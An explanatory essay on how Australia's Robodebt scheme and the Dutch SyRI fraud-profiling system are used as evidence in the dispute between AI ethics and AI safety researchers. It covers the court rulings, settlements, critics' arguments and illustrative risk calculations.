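# How Robodebt and SyRI are used as evidence in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

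## What were Robodebt and SyRI, and who disagrees about what they show?

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used software to claim back welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people between about 2015 and 2019. SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* ("risk indication system"), was a Dutch government tool that linked personal data from many public bodies and flagged people for fraud investigation. In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that it had no lawful basis for debts calculated by Robodebt's method, and in February 2020 judges in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI.

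Robodebt's core calculation was a division, and the Dutch State described SyRI's method as a simple decision tree. Neither system was what people now mean by advanced AI. Writers on AI nevertheless cite these cases, or others like them, on both sides of a dispute between researchers who study harm from systems already in use and researchers who worry about losing control of far more capable ones.

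### Robodebt

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, bases each payment on what a person earned that fortnight, while the Australian Taxation Office uses annual income. Officials can compare the two sets of records through the Tax File Number, a common identifier that dates from 1988. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) point out in *Robodebt* that government agencies in various countries have matched data in this way since the mid-1980s; Robodebt changed what happened after the records were compared.

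Before Robodebt, caseworkers treated the computer's approximations as raw data, according to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*, which summarises research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. They checked the details by hand and contacted the claimant or the employer to resolve discrepancies before anyone mentioned a debt.

Under the new scheme, called the Online Compliance Intervention, software took over most of this work. The department piloted the scheme in 2015 and launched it in 2016. The software compared the earnings a person had reported to Centrelink with the annual income on file at the tax office. If the two differed, it generated a letter asking the person to account for the difference, usually through an online portal. People who could produce payslips or bank statements for the relevant fortnights could correct the record. For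 people who could not, or who did not reply, the software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and treated the difference as a debt. The agency tried to recover the money, sometimes through outside debt collectors.

An invented example shows what averaging does. Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13, while drawing a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Suppose also that the rules let a claimant earn A$100 a fortnight without penalty (the free area) and cut the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above that (the taper). The person earned nothing while on the benefit, so the full A$500 was due each fortnight and the true debt is zero.

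The tax office's file holds only the year's total, A$26,000. Spread over 26 fortnights, that makes A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when the person had no job. For each of those the sum then runs as follows:

- reduction in benefit: (1,000 − 100) × 0.50 = A$450
- benefit supposedly due: 500 − 450 = A$50
- supposed overpayment: 500 − 50 = A$450

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to 13 × 450 = A$5,850, out of A$6,500 that the person had every right to.

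The same sum would be correct for a person who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, declared none of it and drew A$500 in benefits each fortnight. That person would also have A$26,000 on file at the tax office, and would owe A$11,700. The annual figure can't distinguish these two people, but payslips could, as could a phone call to the employer, a step that Robodebt dropped. Averaging assumes steady earnings, and Clarke and colleagues cite research showing that most benefit recipients' earnings vary a great deal over the year, so the assumption was wrong for most of the people assessed this way.

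The burden of proof also moved from Centrelink to the claimant. Before 2016, Centrelink accepted that it had to establish a debt before pursuing it. Afterwards, claimants had to disprove the debt, often with documents from years earlier and from former employers. Clarke and colleagues write that recipients had to "prosecute their innocence". The letters made this harder than necessary because they didn't explain the calculation, left out the compliance helpline's number, and sent people to a portal that was difficult to use with poor internet access. The data matching also had faults, including trouble with employers whose names were spelled differently in the two databases.

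The government hoped to recover A$2.3 billion. Overpayment was a real problem, but its size was disputed. Clarke and colleagues report official estimates of A$1.5 billion to A$4 billion a year, out of roughly A$160 billion in payments, and rival estimates less than a tenth as large. The department sent letters to more than a million current and former claimants, and followed up some of them four to ten times.

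Robodebt's legal end came in November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought against the Commonwealth over a debt calculated by averaging. The government conceded that averaged tax data could not by itself establish that she owed anything. The court made its declaration with the government's agreement, so it never heard a defence of averaging in her case.

Writers usually quote figures from a class action that began the same month. The Commonwealth had unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people and had taken A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found slightly different totals, A$1.751 billion and A$746 million, but the difference doesn't affect any argument about the case.

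The government settled the class action in November 2020, and a Federal Court judge approved the settlement in June 2021. Press reports value it at A$1.8 billion or more, which is misleading because most of that was not new money for claimants. Going by the court's figures, A$751 million was a refund of their own money, and roughly A$980 million was debt that the government stopped demanding. The new money was about A$112 million, which The Conversation describes as interest. That is an average of less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people.

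The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that officials had continued Robodebt despite legal warnings. It called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement*, 2025). Its hearings also reopened the question of compensation, and in September 2024 the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement they had themselves negotiated. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that the applicants believed the first settlement was not fair and reasonable in light of the further evidence.

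A year later the government agreed to pay another A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is compensation, A$13.5 million covers legal costs, and up to A$60 million covers administering the settlement. Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. According to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people had registered, an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments from mid-2028, more than eight years after the government's concession.

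The New Daily reports that Robodebt cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, a little more than it was supposed to raise. It also reports that some people the scheme pursued went without food, and that some took their own lives.

### SyRI

Unlike Robodebt, which issued debts, SyRI flagged people as suspect. The fullest public description of SyRI is the ruling that ended it, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), but it has gaps because the State withheld parts of the method from the judges.

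The legislation that gave SyRI a legal basis dates from January 2014, but the practice of linking records is older. In 2005, a project called Waterproof compared water companies' consumption figures with the records of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities to check their living situation. After the Dutch data protection authority criticised this, investigators set up an environment they called the black box, where they linked files and developed risk profiles until 2010.

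A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality, the tax administration and a benefits agency, formed an alliance and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run one. The law listed 17 categories of data that they could pool. These covered work, tax, fines, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, permits, health insurance and whether a person had to follow a civic integration programme. The court remarked that it was hard to imagine any type of personal data that would not qualify.

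A foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then ran the coded file against a risk model, which assigned points to a set of indicators. The less likely an indicator was to occur, the more points it carried. Cases that scored below a preset cut-off were dropped, and the rest were potential hits. The foundation decoded the hits and passed them to an analysis unit at the ministry's inspectorate, where staff reviewed each one and removed false positives. The remaining hits became risk reports, which were findings that a person or company was worth investigating.

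Nobody lost a benefit through a risk report alone, since an agency had to investigate and could not use the report as its only ground for a penalty. But the report stayed in a register for up to two years, the police and public prosecutors could ask for it, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person it was about that it existed. The government announced the start of each project in its gazette. In at least one Rotterdam project, officials also used a model letter to residents, though no statute required it.

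The State refused to disclose SyRI's model or its full list of indicators, arguing that citizens could then adjust their behaviour. The legislative history gave only a few examples of indicators: two people who claim benefits from separate addresses while living together, a bank balance that multiplies within a year, and a person with several lock-up garages who registers several vehicles in a short time. In court the State added some others, such as a person who draws social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance for married couples. Without the model, the judges could not check the State's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree. They accepted as a working assumption that it involved no deep learning (the technique behind most current AI), but noted that the legislation allowed it.

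The inspectorate had validated only one risk model, and it was for searching neighbourhoods. Between 2015 and the ruling, the government launched five SyRI projects. Three were in named districts of Rotterdam and Haarlem, and a fourth was in parts of Capelle aan den IJssel that the project's title called vulnerable neighbourhoods. At the hearing, the State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants argued that this reinforces itself, because investigators who look harder in one district find more irregularities there than elsewhere, and the findings confirm the district's reputation. They said the stigma then falls on everyone who lives there, including people about whom SyRI never produced a report.

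The claimants were a coalition of civil society groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, and two well-known writers. They sued the State in 2018, and a trade union confederation joined them later. Philip Alston, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, submitted a brief to the court in their support.

The case depended on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Its second paragraph allows a state to interfere only where necessary in a democratic society, which requires, among other things, a fair balance between the purpose and the intrusion. The State won on much of this. The judges agreed that welfare fraud was a serious problem, that the government should use new technology against it, and that the legislation met a pressing social need. They rejected the argument that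 SyRI had to be proven effective beforehand.

The court ruled against the State because the legislation did not strike the right balance. It held that a government applying new technology has a special responsibility to get that balance right, and found this legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". Outsiders could not see how the model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it, so a person had no way to contest a report. Linking so much data carried a risk of bias against people with low incomes or immigrant backgrounds, and secrecy made it impossible to tell whether anyone had dealt with that risk. Each participating body judged for itself whether its own data were necessary, and no independent party reviewed a project as a whole before it began. The court found the human check for false positives inadequate because the way staff made the final selection was also secret.

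The court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, and the State did not appeal. According to the American Society of International Law, Alston called the ruling a "clear victory" for people worried about digital welfare systems. Such critics usually use the term "digital welfare state" for welfare administration that relies on digital data and automated systems to assess, detect, target and punish claimants.

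The SyRI ruling was narrow, which matters for the later argument. The judges found a risk of discrimination but did not find that discrimination had occurred. They did not decide whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under European data protection law. The claimants had not asked for damages, so the case produced no record comparable to Robodebt's of the people affected and the sums involved.

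SyRI played no part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though writers often confuse the two. In that scandal, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents.

### AI ethics and AI safety

In this dispute, *AI ethics* and *AI safety* are the names of two camps. People in AI ethics concentrate on harm from systems already in use, such as discrimination and the denial of rights, while people in AI safety concentrate on loss of control over increasingly capable AI, or catastrophe from it. The worst such outcomes are called existential risks, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places his own work mainly on the safety side, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis.

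AI safety and AI ethics took on their present form from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to adopt AI, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to philosophical work on superintelligence by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to a technical agenda that turned those worries into research problems, such as how people could supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. When a system causes harm, safety researchers tend to ask whether its designers specified the wrong objective, while ethics researchers tend to ask whose interests the objective served and which older inequalities the system carried forward.

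Two open letters intensified the dispute in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how another group of researchers, who also worked on the social risks of AI, objected to the March letter. They thought its signatories gave speculative dangers too much attention and disregarded harm that the AI industry was already causing. In June the journal *Nature* took a similar position in an editorial, under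 a headline calling for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

More of the hostility comes from AI ethics than from AI safety. Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He has a stake in that finding, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, also found open confrontation more often in ethics papers than in safety papers. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent people to warn of extinction, ranks that danger above bias and discrimination, but he has also said that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention.

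On the present-harms reading, Robodebt and SyRI show that governments already harm poor people with automated systems, and that this harm deserves attention and money ahead of speculative risks from advanced AI. On the safety reading, cases like these illustrate on a small scale what more capable AI could do. An organisation pursues a measurable proxy for its goal at the expense of the goal itself (proxy gaming), and the people who should supervise the system lose control of it. Few authors set out either argument in full, so readers have to piece together parts of both from material written for other purposes.

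How separate the two camps are depends on what one counts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other side. They classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 59 tried to connect the two fields, and 32 were openly confrontational. The 95.4 per cent figure reflects lack of discussion more than hostility, since a technical paper on bias in hiring software would count as disengaged if it never mentioned extinction. The same study found that the two fields share concerns about transparency and weak governance, both of which bear directly on SyRI.

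Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI ethics or AI safety. Yet of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set, 51 per cent had a record that mixed the two. That figure probably overstates the overlap, because the study sorted papers by keywords and counted a paper as mixed if it contained one term from each list. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two communities are closed to each other.

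Bristow and colleagues go further and treat the two camps as stereotypes that people would do better to drop. They note that members of both support many of the same regulations and distrust technology companies' promises. They also object to using "safety" to refer only to human extinction, because that excludes harm to people from, for example, a discriminatory system in law enforcement. The same objection applies to Robodebt, given the deaths.

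Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, rejects the picture for a different reason. In her July 2023 post "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", she denies that there was a single group to split. Bristow and colleagues cite the post for the claim that worries about rogue AI are rooted in eugenics, and for the suggestion that extinction appeals to elites as a topic because they are unlikely to suffer from AI before everyone else does.

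In her later work, she treats AI ethics and AI safety as very different projects. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in placing the goal of artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, within a family of ideologies that includes longtermism and effective altruism. She sees automated decisions about people mainly as a way to obscure who is accountable, and her examples include Virginia Eubanks's research on automated processes that deny people social benefits. On the podcast All Tomorrows, she contrasted "fake imagined harms" with the real harm the technology does.

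If Bender is right, Robodebt belongs to a long line of work on how states treat the poor, and AI safety writers are borrowing the case from outside that field rather than disputing it within a shared discipline. That affects who has earned the authority to speak about such cases, and perhaps who should receive research money, but not whether the comparison is a good one. AI safety writers could be right that income averaging resembles a failure to expect from more capable machines even if they have never studied welfare, and decades of work on welfare don't guarantee sound judgment about which risks should come first.

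## How do critics of automated welfare use the cases to put present harms first?

Most of the people who documented the harm in Robodebt, SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did not compare it with existential risk. Academics, journalists and campaigners made that comparison in response to the extinction statement of May 2023 or the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park that November. Few of them mention Robodebt or SyRI, so a reader has to combine their ranking of risks with other writers' accounts of the harm to get the whole present-harms argument.

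### Alston's report and the SyRI case

Philip Alston wrote about both schemes as UN Special Rapporteur, before legal proceedings over either had ended. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2019) drew on about 60 submissions from governments, campaign groups, academics and others in 34 countries. He lists Robodebt among system failures that caused major problems for large numbers of claimants, and lists both Robodebt and SyRI among schemes that governments introduced with too little attention to the law. He also cites SyRI in a footnote to support the claim that governments often overstate welfare fraud.

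Alston's main claim is that governments often cut welfare budgets, narrowed eligibility and punished claimants more harshly as they digitised welfare, and that the software made these choices look scientific and neutral. He writes that the technologies "reflect political choices made by humans" and are not the inevitable result of scientific progress. He also describes a reversal of accountability, in which claimants must convince the state that they deserve help. Robodebt is a clear example, because claimants had to disprove their own debts.

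The report does not mention existential risk, and Alston's complaint about misplaced attention is about other human rights work. When he presented the report in New York a week after its publication, he said that the human rights community was "too often looking in the wrong direction" (*Statement by Philip Alston*, 2019). Researchers had written a great deal about privacy, discrimination, fair trials and free expression, and very little about welfare. On his account, the work that drew attention away from the digital welfare state included some of what people now call AI ethics.

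He also argues from harm that has not yet happened. In his best-known phrase, he warns that the world may stumble "zombie-like" into a "digital welfare dystopia", where governments match data without restriction, punish the slightest irregularity and monitor claimants around the clock. He offers this forecast as a reason to act early. Writers who use his examples to argue that proven harm should come before predicted harm are adding a principle that he did not use.

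Alston's intervention in the SyRI case has the same focus on poverty. Christiaan van Veen, who worked with him on the brief to the court, explains in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019) that Alston intervened because the government had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods and few courts had yet examined such systems. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) includes Alston's comparison of the method to "fraud inspectors knocking on every door in a certain area". The court decided the case on privacy grounds, but according to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Dutch SyRI Case*, it was Alston who drew attention to what it meant for the right to social security.

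Van Veen's account of the hearing in October 2019 supports the point about neighbourhoods. The judges mentioned Bloemendaal, one of the richest municipalities in the country, and asked why a large number of benefit claimants in another place should justify using SyRI there. The State's lawyer admitted that the authorities usually had no specific evidence of more fraud in the districts they chose; they considered the higher share of residents on benefits a sufficient reason.

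Even so, Alston was cautious about harm in his brief. He wrote that SyRI posed "significant potential threats to human rights", as quoted by the American Society of International Law. After the judgment, he praised it chiefly as a precedent for other welfare systems. In a statement published by Scoop as *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), he called it one of the first times that a court anywhere had relied on human rights grounds to stop welfare authorities from using digital technology.

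### Amnesty International

Amnesty International's most detailed work in this area, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), is about the childcare benefits scandal, not SyRI. It describes a "risk classification model" that the Dutch tax authority adopted in 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit. Unlike Robodebt, the model was partly self-learning, so it could adjust its own workings with experience. One input was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher risk scores. When an applicant scored high, the authority suspended payments and assigned a civil servant to investigate, but the civil servant could not see what had produced the score.

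A missing signature on a contract was enough for the tax authority to reclaim all the benefit that a family had received, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. Some families lost their homes. Amnesty puts much of the blame on the authority itself, which had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself and so had a reason to seize money whether or not the accusations were correct. Amnesty calls the software model a "small but important" part of a scandal that also involved harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and officials who failed to act on warnings.

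Amnesty does not mention existential risk when it sets out the findings and scope of that report. It took up the subject in 2023 in *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence*, where Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman respond to the extinction statement. They call the statement a "brutal double irony" because its signatories included the heads of companies that were building the technology and had the power to make it safer. They ask those companies to assess how their products affect human rights. They do not mention a welfare system or deny that extinction is possible.

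A week before the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, promoted AI as a way to "clamp down" on benefit fraud. On the day the summit opened, Amnesty International UK's *Sunak's AI Summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of the technology* quoted Damini Satija, who led Amnesty's work on algorithmic accountability, as saying that the summit should not "be led by speculation about the 'existential threats'" of AI. As examples of present harms that the government was ignoring, she said that Britain's own welfare department had unfairly singled out disabled people for fraud investigations, and that the Dutch tax authority had used a discriminatory system against parents in the childcare scandal.

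Two of Satija's colleagues, David Nolan and Hajira Maryam, went further a few days later in PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*. They contrasted the talk of existential threats with the experience of people whose right to social security had been threatened by AI tools. They worried that Britain's new AI Safety Institute would study the long-term risks of the most advanced models "at the cost of present-day risks". This is more specific than most complaints about distraction because it describes a trade-off within a particular institution.

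Amnesty's position softened soon afterwards. At the start of 2024, Nolan, Maryam and Kleinman called for protection from both "the present and future harms of AI" in *The Urgent but Difficult Task of Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They asked lawmakers to base regulation on the harms that researchers had already documented.

At later summits Amnesty turned its criticism to industry and governments. Before the Paris meeting of February 2025, Amnesty International (2025) urged governments not to let corporate interests sway them at the expense of people whom AI systems were already harming. After the Delhi meeting a year later, Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) cited an automated system in the Indian state of Telangana that had shut thousands of people out of support with food, income and housing. The statement does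 not mention existential risk. In it, Amnesty criticised the race for economic growth, the alliance between governments and industry, and the lack of binding rules. Amnesty used automated welfare to argue for regulation in Delhi as it had at Bletchley, so its case does not depend on opposing people who believe AI could cause extinction.

### Robodebt and the extinction statement

The clearest use of Robodebt against existential risk is in a 2023 news article about the reaction to the extinction statement, published in the Australian Computer Society's Information Age. The main critic in the article was Tim Miller, co-director of the University of Melbourne's Centre of AI and Digital Ethics. Miller thought it "ridiculous" to put AI on the same level as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, all of which either exist or could strike tomorrow. In a tweet reproduced in the article, he wrote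 that the most powerful AI "predicts word sequences", and that the comparison "distracts from actual threats from contemporary AI models". He added that the actual harm falls disproportionately on poor people and people of colour, "not tech bros".

The journalist then describes Robodebt as an illegal programme that did large-scale harm with a simple algorithm, and says this happened because humans were removed from decisions, "not because a rogue computer wanted to hurt welfare recipients". The sentence follows Miller's remarks so closely that a reader could easily take it for his, but nothing in the article shows that he chose the example or would explain it in the same way.

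The journalist is right that there was no rogue computer. Robodebt shows that AI doesn't have to be highly intelligent to do serious damage, but it doesn't show how likely a more capable system is to do damage of another kind.

The other half of the explanation is only partly right. Robodebt did remove caseworkers, but people were in charge throughout and kept it going despite legal warnings. Alston's account, in which technology is used to carry out a political choice, fits this better. A government could fix the problem by rehiring caseworkers if their absence caused it, but if senior officials wanted the policy, new caseworkers under the same instructions might have sent out much the same debts.

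Miller's argument is also weak where it describes AI as a predictor of word sequences. He was judging the models of May 2023, and the description fits today's systems less well because they carry out long tasks as agents. His point about who suffers from automated decisions doesn't depend on that description.

The article also quotes a reply from Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the Australian Catholic University who had signed the statement. He said the biggest difference between AI and the other threats was that AI was "completely unregulated", and he wanted governments to monitor systems for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking computers and deceiving their users. He did not address Robodebt. The article includes a tweet in which Emily Bender accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from what they were doing. Her list of those practices includes data theft,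 energy use, bias and the pollution of information, but not welfare.

### Other critics of the Bletchley summit

Many civil society groups made similar complaints at the time of the Bletchley summit, and welfare was one example among several. The Citizens' *AI Summit Press Release* (2023), which announced a rival "People's Summit", accused the official event of looking "years into the future" while ignoring present damage. An open letter reported by Computer Weekly called the summit "overly focused on speculation". It illustrated the harms "felt in the here and now" with algorithms that fired people or unfairly profiled them for loans, and with police surveillance.

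Civil society participants at the summit did mention welfare in a statement they issued there. In CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), they listed "automated decision making systems that determine access to social benefits" among the uses of AI that already shape people's lives, and asked governments to prioritize regulating well-established harms. They also wrote of AI's "current and future trajectory", so they were not asking anyone to stop thinking ahead.

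One of the organisations behind the statement was the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, as its *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* records. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023), the institute's executive director, told the assembled ministers and executives that a handful of companies were gaining control over the economy and social institutions. That argument applies only partly to the welfare cases, because Robodebt and SyRI were government schemes, and ministers, officials and legislators took the decisions that made them unlawful.

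Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology supports the complaint with an argument from engineering. In AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he writes that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from "well-studied and documented harms". He adds that the methods AI companies use to make models safe have little to do with safety engineering as the nuclear and aviation industries practise it. Engineers in those fields study how software interacts with its users and surroundings, because reliable software can still be dangerous in the wrong setting. Robodebt would have suited this argument well, since its arithmetic worked as designed and the fault lay in how the department used the result. However, Dobbe uses neither Robodebt nor the Dutch cases, and instead draws a comparison with an American company that sold contaminated peanuts.

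### AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decision-making, covered SyRI in its 2020 report. Müller and Spielkamp set out its position on existential risk in a separate paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, which mentions neither SyRI nor Robodebt. They write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but refuses to make artificial general intelligence its sole focus. They object to a way of setting priorities that they associate with longtermism, which they define as the idea that far-future effects should dominate present decisions, and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation.

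These critics mainly object to the use of expected value, which multiplies how much is at stake by how likely it is. An invented example shows why. Suppose that a research project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. The expected gain is a trillion divided by a million, or one million lives. That is more than twice the number of people against whom Robodebt raised unlawful debts, and most of those people lost money, not their lives. This calculation would rank the research project far above preventing Robodebt, and would still rank it higher if Robodebt had been ten times as large.

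Müller and Spielkamp have two objections to such sums. First, the probability comes from experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened, not from a measured frequency like that of a coin toss, and the calculation makes those judgements look more precise than they are. Second, the method assumes that people may add up harms and trade them against each other, whereas in an ethics of rights a benefit elsewhere cannot simply outweigh the violation of a person's basic rights. The seemingly neutral mathematics therefore has a philosophy that allows such trades built into it.

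They also argue that human rights violations can erode democracy, and that a weakened democracy may fail to coordinate against an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as the one through misaligned AI, and say that longtermists give it far less attention, though they admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research. If they are right, a scandal like Robodebt matters even to someone who cares only about existential risk, because it weakens the institutions that would have to respond.

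The objection to huge numbers works best against people who rely on them. A person who fears a catastrophe within a few decades can leave out future generations, because a 1 per cent chance of killing the 8 billion people alive now comes to 80 million expected deaths. That argument would still be open to the objection from rights and to doubt about where the 1 per cent comes from.

### The argument step by step

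No single text among these sets out the whole argument with Robodebt or SyRI as its evidence. Put together from their parts, it runs like this:

1. Automated welfare systems have already done serious harm, and courts and official inquiries have established it.
2. The cause was the way institutions used their power over poor people, and no machine needed aims or great intelligence of its own.
3. People already know remedies for harm of this kind.
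4. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, so effort spent on speculative risks from advanced AI is unavailable for present harm.
5. Therefore present harm should come first.

Robodebt is stronger evidence than SyRI that automated welfare has already harmed people. The SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, which is a legal wrong in itself, but there is no record of victims and losses comparable to Robodebt's. Critics who want a Dutch example of ruined families need to use the childcare scandal, as Satija evidently recognized.

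Alston and Amnesty are the best sources for the claim about institutional power, which matters to the argument because it implies that the failure was political. If a government wanted to recover money from poor people and did not check the law carefully, research on controlling superintelligent machines would not have helped those people. The claim doesn't show that advanced AI is harmless, though, and a government that misuses a simple tool could presumably misuse a powerful one.

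Alston recommends a proper legal basis, a non-digital alternative for every claimant and systems that their users help to design. Amnesty wants binding assessments of a system's effect on human rights before and during its use, and a ban on using nationality in risk scores. The cases show that courts can stop an unlawful system, but also that this remedy is slow. Robodebt's victims were still waiting for compensation more than six years after the government conceded.

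*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives the fullest defence of the claim that attention is limited. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and their two co-authors are AI researchers, one of them a vice president at Google. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems and funders must choose. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so public attention tends to concentrate on one issue. As a comparison, they note that a large asteroid impact could wipe out humanity, but societies spend little on preventing one because it is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. They add that rules written with superintelligence in mind could interfere with other goals. Limits on publishing AI models, for example, might make the industry less transparent and less competitive.

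A person could accept all four premises and still put extinction first because it is worse, so the argument also needs a principle that ranks known suffering above speculative suffering. Richards and colleagues come closest to stating one when they write that the "foremost concern" should be massive, unnecessary suffering "of the sort that we know is possible". They support this priority by arguing that extinction is very unlikely and that people would see it coming, because a hostile AI would first need control of mines, power stations, factories or weapons. Their examples of present harm include biased decision-making systems, but they cite no welfare case.

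### A strong and a weak version

The strong version of the argument is that talk of existential risk is a harmful distraction. Miller and Dobbe hold this view, as do Nolan and Maryam in their article on Bletchley. Bender goes further and describes the distraction as deliberate. Her charge also requires proof of a motive, while Miller could be right about the effect of the extinction statement even if every signatory was sincere. Both claims depend on the empirical question of whether attention to extinction reduces attention to present harm. Robodebt and SyRI can't be used to answer it, because the Australian scheme began years before the extinction statement and the court had ended SyRI three years before it.

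The weak version of the argument is only that nobody should neglect present harm. The civil society participants at Bletchley took this position when they asked for rules that would serve people now and later, as did Amnesty's Nolan, Maryam and Kleinman in 2024. It doesn't need the premise about limited attention, and it leaves open which risk is greater. Geoffrey Hinton could accept it, since he ranks extinction above bias and discrimination but calls both urgent.

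Richards and colleagues take a position between the two. They write that a focus on extinction "may itself be harmful" and oppose making it a global priority, but they want some research on it to continue, partly because work on manipulation by AI would be useful anyway. AlgorithmWatch is also hard to classify. Müller and Spielkamp accept that research on long-term safety and work on present accountability could inform each other. They think this stops working once one side adopts a method of calculation that always gives extinction priority, so they ask longtermists to give up that method but not their concern for the future.

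## Does proof of present harm show that it deserves priority over future risk?

Few harms from automated decisions are as well documented as Robodebt's. The present-harms argument is that, given this record, such harm should take priority over the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Ranking the two requires evidence about both, but the welfare cases don't show how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much anyone could do to prevent it.

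The record also covers the past, while a funder or legislator has to decide what to do next. A new effort cannot spare Robodebt's victims their debts, but it might stop another government from repeating the scheme. Both camps therefore want resources to prevent harm that has not happened yet. Critics of automated welfare have better evidence for their forecast, because they can point to similar schemes in several countries, while an extinction caused by AI has no precedent.

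Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself closer to AI safety, argued in 2023 that the dispute is not really about time, because people who dismiss extinction risk think the danger is unreal or that nobody can know whether it is real. Häggström also treats this as a core issue. If Meredith Whittaker, a well-known critic of the AI industry, is right to call the danger a "ghost story", there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere, but if she is wrong, efforts to silence the subject are misguided. Robodebt does not help settle whether the danger of extinction is real.

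### A break-even sum

An invented sum shows which number is missing. Suppose that a campaign would spare 400,000 people a wrongful debt, which is roughly the scale of Robodebt, and that a wrongful debt is a thousandth as bad as a death. Suppose also that a rival effort, costing the same, would slightly lower the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive. The two are equally valuable when the rival lowers that chance by this much:

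- value of the campaign: 400,000 × 1/1,000 = 400 lives
- reduction needed to match it: 400 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 5 in 100 million

The required reduction in risk depends on how bad a wrongful debt is, but it is small in any case. If a debt is a hundredth as bad as a death, the rival needs to lower the risk by 5 in 10 million. Even if every debt were as bad as a death, a reduction of 5 in 100,000 would be enough.

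These thresholds look easy to reach. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as extinction. If the risk is 5 per cent, the rival effort has to remove only a millionth of that risk.

But nobody knows how to tell whether a particular research grant does that. The grant might achieve nothing, or make matters worse, for example by making a dangerous product easier to sell. Robodebt provides the figure of 400,000 and some idea of how bad a wrongful debt can be, but it can't show that work on extinction falls below the threshold. Safety advocates, for their part, need more than the threshold's being low to show that their work is above it.

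### Small probabilities and large stakes

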